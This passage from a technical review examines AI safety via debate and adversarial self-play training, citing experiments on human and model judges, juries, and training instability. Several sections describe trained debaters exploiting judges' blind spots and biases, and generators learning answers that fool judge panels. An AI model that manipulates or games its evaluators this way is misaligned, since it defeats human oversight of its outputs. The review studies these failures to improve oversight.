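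That remedy is a sensible precaution only when the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first helped an eight-billion-parameter judge but made a much weaker one worse, because most of the weaker judge's solutions were wrong. This limits the remedy's use in debate, which is mainly meant for problems the judge cannot solve.

### How people and models respond to debates

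People who judge debates bring their own beliefs to them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues measured how far debates change those beliefs, and in which direction. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only gave up research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not train, defended the statements.

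The study covered 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, 92 people chose a statement before and after reading a debate about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests, where p is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect). Among 80 people who talked to a single consultant instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

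The debates probably helped people find the truth. The rise in accuracy alone doesn't show this, because the group started below 50% and would also have improved if everyone had guessed again. But 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. Random guessing would not produce such a difference. Still, the debates did not make people reliable judges, because their final accuracy of 57.6% is statistically hard to distinguish from a coin toss in a group of 92.

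Results for model judges were mixed. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers had not instructed them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
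| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The gain for GPT-5.2 is barely significant at the usual .05 level, and the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 falls just short of significance. The clearest effect is on Gemma, the smallest of these models, which did no better than guessing after reading the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these models already knew most of the facts, so the debates could add little information but still exposed them to a well-argued case for something false.

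The debaters had no training, so trained debaters could help or mislead a judge more than these figures show.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories and made one side's arguments longer, heavier on jargon, logically flawed or dependent on an early impression. Across 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. The researchers had also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one model judge, so the average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary rhetorical trick. However, a debater in training would similarly keep the tricks that sway its judge, and would try far more of them.

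### Errors that a debater can steer towards

A judge's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how safe it is to rely on in a contest. The theoretical post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge whose answers may vary each time a question is asked. A debate protocol can reduce random errors by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain.

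Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer arguments towards such blind spots. Suppose that a judge is systematically wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can choose among 100 unrelated ways to support its answer, each ending in one claim for the judge to check. The chance that at least one of them ends in a blind spot is

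$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A judge that is 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims could still be wrong in most of its debates if the debater knows its blind spots. The honest debater can try to move the argument elsewhere, but many protocols require it to challenge the claims its opponent offers. Voudouris, Witte and Akata reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 paper on recursive debate, where players repeatedly split claims into smaller ones. Carro and colleagues report that the three consider it crucial for judges to remain reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, as well as on average.

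The argument is theoretical, and nobody knows how many blind spots people have or how easily a model could find them. But it is hard to dismiss, because the models that hacked judges in the training experiments found the judges' weaknesses without being told where to look.

### Juries

Voudouris proposes letting a jury of people judge each debate. The argument is the same as for voting over independent answers. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time:

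$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

With 25 such judges, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

Shared errors can reverse this benefit. Suppose half of the debates are straightforward, and each judge is right 90% of the time. The other half contain an argument that misleads most people, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. The average judge is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five judges is right in 99.1% of the straightforward debates but only 16.3% of the misleading ones, or 57.7% overall, which is worse than a single judge. Adding more judges would bring the jury's accuracy closer to 50%.

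Training makes this worse by making misleading arguments more common. If they appeared in 70% of debates, a single judge would be right 48% of the time and the jury only 41%. A jury that helps in tests with untrained debaters can therefore do worse than a single judge once the debaters are trained.

Carro and colleagues took people who had separately judged the same debate and afterwards put them into 72 groups of three. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence. Both changes have a p-value of .028, but these tests compare verdicts before and after a debate, so they do not show that voting beats a single judge. About 59% of the individual judges in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right after the debate, so voting itself seems to have added about four points. A majority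 of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is roughly the observed result and suggests that the judges' errors were mostly independent.

Confidence was a useful signal in these experiments. About a quarter of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, and 75% of them were right. But debaters could learn to exploit weighting by confidence by making judges confident instead of correct, and the consultant's effect on confidence suggests that this would not be hard. Discussing the verdict in a group after the debate did not improve human judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

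Panels of models gained less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted voting gave 52.5% accuracy before the debate and 55.3% after, which is not a significant change, and seven copies did not do significantly better. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven that combined different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers also gave the members different personas, so the gain may not come from mixing models. They did not test voting with these mixed panels.

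The low figures for models are partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, and in half of the panels most judges held the false one. The experiment shows how a panel handles a shared bias, but not how often real panels would have one.

Evidence from ordinary grading suggests that capable models share many mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the best judges mostly failed on the same answers.

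Zhou's results are more discouraging because they include training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models accepted an answer only when all three agreed. In the most favourable of three runs, it accepted 44% of wrong answers before the generator's training and 55% afterwards, although only the Qwen model's verdicts had served as the reward. Shared mistakes explain only part of this, since judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training. The generator had found answers that looked plausible to each judge separately, and no voting rule can reject an answer that every judge accepts.

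Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help. The panel came to accept 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger Qwen model not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. These runs had no critic to point out mistakes that all the judges had missed. A critic could help a panel in those cases, but only if enough judges can follow the objection. A critic trained on the judges' verdicts would also learn which false objections most of them believe.

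## Why adversarial training stops making progress

A debater that exploits its judge at least keeps winning more often. Training can also stall altogether, even when the judge never makes a mistake. The players may chase each other in circles, one may become too strong for the other to learn from, their responses may become too similar, or they may have nothing left to learn. (Guan and Hou's generator, which hardly changed in training, is a different case, because it could barely play its game to begin with.)

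### Players that chase each other

A simple game shows how two players can keep learning without making progress. Suppose an attacker divides its effort between invented quotations and appeals to authority. Its strategy is a number x, positive if it relies more on quotations and negative if it relies more on authority. The defender's strategy is a number y, positive if it is more vulnerable to quotations and negative if it is more vulnerable to authority. The attacker gains xy and the defender loses the same amount, so the attacker benefits when x and y have the same sign and the defender benefits when they have opposite signs. At equilibrium both numbers are zero, so the attacker uses both tricks equally and the defender guards equally against both.

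In each round, both players take a small step that would help them against the opponent's current strategy. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t$$

Suppose the attacker starts by relying on quotations and the defender starts out balanced.

| Step | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
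| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | 1.64 |

The defender learns to resist quotations and becomes vulnerable to appeals to authority. The attacker switches to those, the defender adapts, and after 63 steps both are back to their original strategies, but in more extreme form. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps it is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times the starting distance. Every update improved a player's performance against its current opponent, but neither player has improved overall.

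The average position over those 100 steps is only about 0.25 from equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. With language models, saving versions of a player during training and choosing one at random for each game can have a similar effect, because the opponent can't prepare for just one strategy.

Old versions are also useful as training partners. In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, each player responds to the whole history of its opponent's moves instead of the latest one. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trains agents that control game characters with a looser version, which draws the newest opponent with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an older one at random. If the newest opponent were drawn 80% of the time and each of four older ones 5% of the time, a defender that forgot how to resist an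 old attack would still lose some games, and those losses would push it to relearn the defence.

Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic method. As *COvolve* (2026) describes it, PSRO plays every saved version of one player against every saved version of the other, calculates the best mixture of the saved versions, trains a new player against that mixture and adds it to the collection. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the equilibrium among the saved players approaches that of the full game as the collection grows. But going from ten versions of each player to twenty raises the number of pairings from 100 to 400, which takes a lot of compute when each game is a long exchange between language models.

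Learning from old opponents is not enough on its own. In the xy game, players who take small steps against the average of all earlier opponents spiral outwards faster than players who take steps against the latest one, because they react to outdated positions. The guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO assume that players find a strong response to the whole pool, and these guarantees apply to the mixture of saved strategies rather than to the final player alone.

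### What regret minimization adds

A player's regret is the reward it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, minus what it actually earned. If both players' average regret falls towards zero in a zero-sum game, the average of their play approaches an equilibrium, even if their latest strategies keep cycling. Reducing regret is difficult in a debate because there are far too many possible speeches for a player to try them all.

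Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied what players can achieve if they have an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. With an exact oracle, no efficient method can keep regret low in every game of this size. If the oracle adds random noise to the scores before choosing, an existing method brings average regret down to roughly

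$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

where N is the number of possible speeches and T is the number of rounds. If a speech contains 1,000 bits of information, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 693. Getting average regret down to 0.1 would then take about 69,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. That is a lot of debates, but vastly fewer than the number of speeches. The noise helps because a player that always chose the exact best response would be predictable.

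The researchers then added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. A third copy judged the debates and reported its probabilities after each round. In one condition, they slightly altered the probabilities that the debaters saw. In another, the debaters sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Combining the two changes made the judge pick the correct answer significantly more often than in ordinary debates (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

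This is weak support for the theory. The researchers compared three kinds of noise with the ordinary debates, so they had three chances to find an effect, and a p-value just under 0.05 is not very surprising. More importantly, the experiment involved no training, so it can show only that some randomness may improve a debate, not whether noise prevents cycling.

### One-sided games

Training also stalls if one player wins nearly every game. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions to a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts five, the mean reward is 0.625. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the accepted solutions an advantage of +0.375 and the rejected ones −0.625. If the critic gets all eight rejected, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing, although it is the player that most needs to improve.

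The critic stops learning as well. If it writes eight critiques of one solution and all of them win, their advantages are zero, and training can't favour an accurate critique over a bluff. Both players can therefore stop improving while the judge is accepting bad arguments.

This becomes common well before one player wins every game. The table assumes groups of eight independent games with no draws.

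| Stronger player's win rate | Groups in which one player wins every game |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Finer rewards delay the problem. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on each exchange, which can separate a solution that won one vote from one that won none. But averaging can't help once the verdicts are unanimous. Their critic won on almost every problem until they limited the length of its critiques.

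### Models that stop reasoning

When one model dominates, its responses all get the same reward. The responses themselves can also become alike, because reinforcement learning makes successful responses more likely and the model gradually stops trying others. If a model uses a strategy in 1% of its responses, the strategy appears in only about 8% of groups of eight responses, so training has few chances to make it common again, even if it would now work well.

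Researchers have seen this in word games and simple board games, where a program decides the winner and there is no judge to fool. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained models on Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and, without using the word, tries to get the defender to use it by accident. The defender wins by announcing the correct word and loses by announcing a wrong one. If nobody has won after a fixed number of turns, the game is a draw.

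In a method called SPAG, the models first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself, so that they would follow the rules. They then played against copies of themselves for three rounds of training. The table shows a combined score across eight tests, mostly of reasoning.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
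| Imitation, then ordinary instruction examples | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the self-play runs also included ordinary instruction examples. Compared with that row, self-play added about one point. Progress had not stopped after three rounds, but that is a short test.

In SPAG, Cheng and colleagues found that penalizing the moves of losing players could make training unstable and damage the models' general language ability. This is probably because a penalty makes one response less likely without making any particular better response more likely. To keep training stable, they trained each role only on the games it had won, mixed in the ordinary examples and penalized the model for moving too far from its previous version. Even then, the players won with less and less communication. That may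 be efficient play, but it leaves less text in which to practise reasoning.

#### Separate baselines for each role

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, found a more dramatic collapse. They trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Some positions are easier to win from than others. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%. It earns 0.4 on average and the second player earns −0.4. If training used the raw rewards, it would credit the first player for an advantage that comes from moving first. SPIRAL instead keeps a running average for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward:

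$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Here R is the reward, b is the average reward for that role and A is the advantage. In the example, the first player's advantage is about +0.6 after a win and −1.4 after a loss, and the second player's is about +1.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss.

Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps. Its responses shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just the name of a move. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at about the same time. The updates to its weights became very erratic and then shrank to nearly zero, so it had little chance of recovering. With the baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the updates remained steady.

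As in MADA-RL, subtracting a baseline only changes how noisy the updates are, so the collapse suggests that noise alone can leave a model stuck in one behavior. This may also be why separate normalization mattered in Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied a method where one model both writes and solves programming problems. It measured the loss of variety directly, using entropy, which is high when the model's next word is hard to predict. Entropy fell during self-play, but more slowly when the model was no longer trained to write problems. The researchers suspect that training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights.

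The problems a model writes can also look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes models that write varied problems within each batch but return to the same types from one round of training to the next. They may also reword problems without changing the reasoning needed to solve them. A measure that only compares the wording of problems within a batch would miss both kinds of repetition.

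#### Fixed opponents

SPIRAL also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play and levelled off. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a static opponent. The reasoning scores are better evidence for this, because real improvement would also raise the win rate. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse.

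*MARSHAL* (2025), which also trains models on games, found that models trained against fixed expert opponents did considerably worse on unfamiliar games than those trained through self-play. In both studies, a changing opponent rewarded the model for learning more than one way to win. With self-play on all three games, SPIRAL raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% for a model trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a stronger model. The gains still began to level off in longer runs.

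### What a 50% win rate can hide

When a model plays against itself, its win rate stays near 50% whether or not it is improving. Testing it against a slightly older version is only a little more informative. At steps 16, 128 and 384, SPIRAL's model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. If each version beat the one from 16 steps earlier 51.5% of the time, and these advantages added up as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the starting model in about 81% of games, but it might win only half if training were cycling through strategies that beat one another.

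Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with a cross-play matrix. They save both players at several points in training and match each saved generator against each saved critic. The hypothetical figures below show how often the generator wins.

| Match | Both improving | Cycling | No longer learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator and critic from the same stage | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle generator against early critic | 65% | 70% | 50% |
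| Late generator against middle critic | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| Late generator against early critic | 80% | 30% | 50% |

Ordinary self-play provides only the information in the first row. The next two rows show that something is changing, but only the last row distinguishes progress from a cycle.

Kenton and colleagues made such a matrix for one of their debate runs, with a 100-word limit on critiques. They matched each saved player with opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Later generators won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given generator until about 25%. Beyond those points, neither player improved consistently. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling, and the generator's accuracy on validation problems levelled off around the same time.

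The matrix only covers players from nearby stages, so a slow cycle could look like progress, as the table above shows. A slow cycle is unlikely here because the generator's accuracy was also rising in the first 40% of training, and the small, consistent gains that a slow cycle would produce were missing afterwards. Wallace and colleagues' comparison for GPT-Red was more thorough because it matched attackers against every saved defender.

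The generator could still have learned more mathematics, since the same starting model became even more accurate when it trained on the correct answers. It probably stopped improving because it ran out of useful feedback, as the critic could recognise more mistakes than it could convince the judge of. In that case, a better critic would not help much unless the judge also improved.

Saturation also depends on the model. *Tool-R0* (2026) had models create their own practice tasks for using software tools. It found that small models made large early gains and then levelled off, while a larger one was still improving after five rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what its own data can teach it, more training only makes it imitate itself.

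A broken source of tasks can also cause a plateau that looks like saturation. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which one role, the inventor, writes mathematical statements and another, the solver, tries to prove them. Over long runs, the inventor learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated statements that didn't help the solver improve. When the researchers had a language model assess whether each statement was useful, a model with seven billion parameters kept improving. After 200 rounds, it solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts per problem.

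### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence from language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower learning rate | Cycling | Kenton and colleagues used one, but made no comparison |
| Penalty for drifting from an earlier version | Cycling, loss of variety | SPAG worked best with a moderate penalty |
| Separate baselines for each role | Loss of reasoning | SPIRAL collapsed without them |
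| Curriculum | One-sided games, saturation | Helpful in attacks and in self-generated problems |
| Pool of opponents | Cycling, narrow strategies | Used for attackers, not for judged debates |
| Separate weights | Interference between roles | No direct comparison in judged debates |

Smaller learning steps reduce the outward spiral in the xy game but don't end it. With steps a tenth of the size and ten times as many of them, the players circle the equilibrium the same number of times but finish 1.05 away from it instead of 1.64. Kenton and colleagues don't report a debate run at their higher learning rate, so their results don't show how much the lower rate helped.

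A drift penalty can stop the cycle, but it also pulls the players back towards where they started. Suppose the penalty in the xy game pulls each player towards its starting position with a strength of c times its distance from there. If c is 0.1, the players spiral inwards and settle about 0.1 from equilibrium. If c is 1, they settle 0.71 from equilibrium, which is also their distance from the starting point. Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied SPAG's penalty, and a middle value gave the best reasoning scores. SPIRAL used no such penalty and remained stable with its baselines, so a penalty isn't always necessary.

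A curriculum keeps the games hard enough to be informative but not hopeless. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker before its defender started learning, which seemed to help. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that when a model writes its own problems, a strict filter on which ones enter training kept training stable with every reward tested, and that no reward was enough without the filter. *GameSmith* (2026) tackles saturation by generating new two-player games, so the model doesn't depend on a few human-written ones. The rules of these games decide who wins, so the model can't get more reward by flattering a judge, but a debate has no such rules for deciding who is right.

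The evidence for opponent pools comes mainly from red-teaming. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) builds on PSRO to train collections of attackers and defenders, and GPT-Red's designers used several defenders to keep its attacks varied. Neither shows that a pool would improve a judged debate. Keeping old critics in the pool might preserve their ways of fooling the judge as well as their skill at finding mistakes.

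Giving the generator and the critic separate weights would stop them from interfering with each other's learning, but it would not prevent cycling. The two players in the xy game share no parameters and still cycle.
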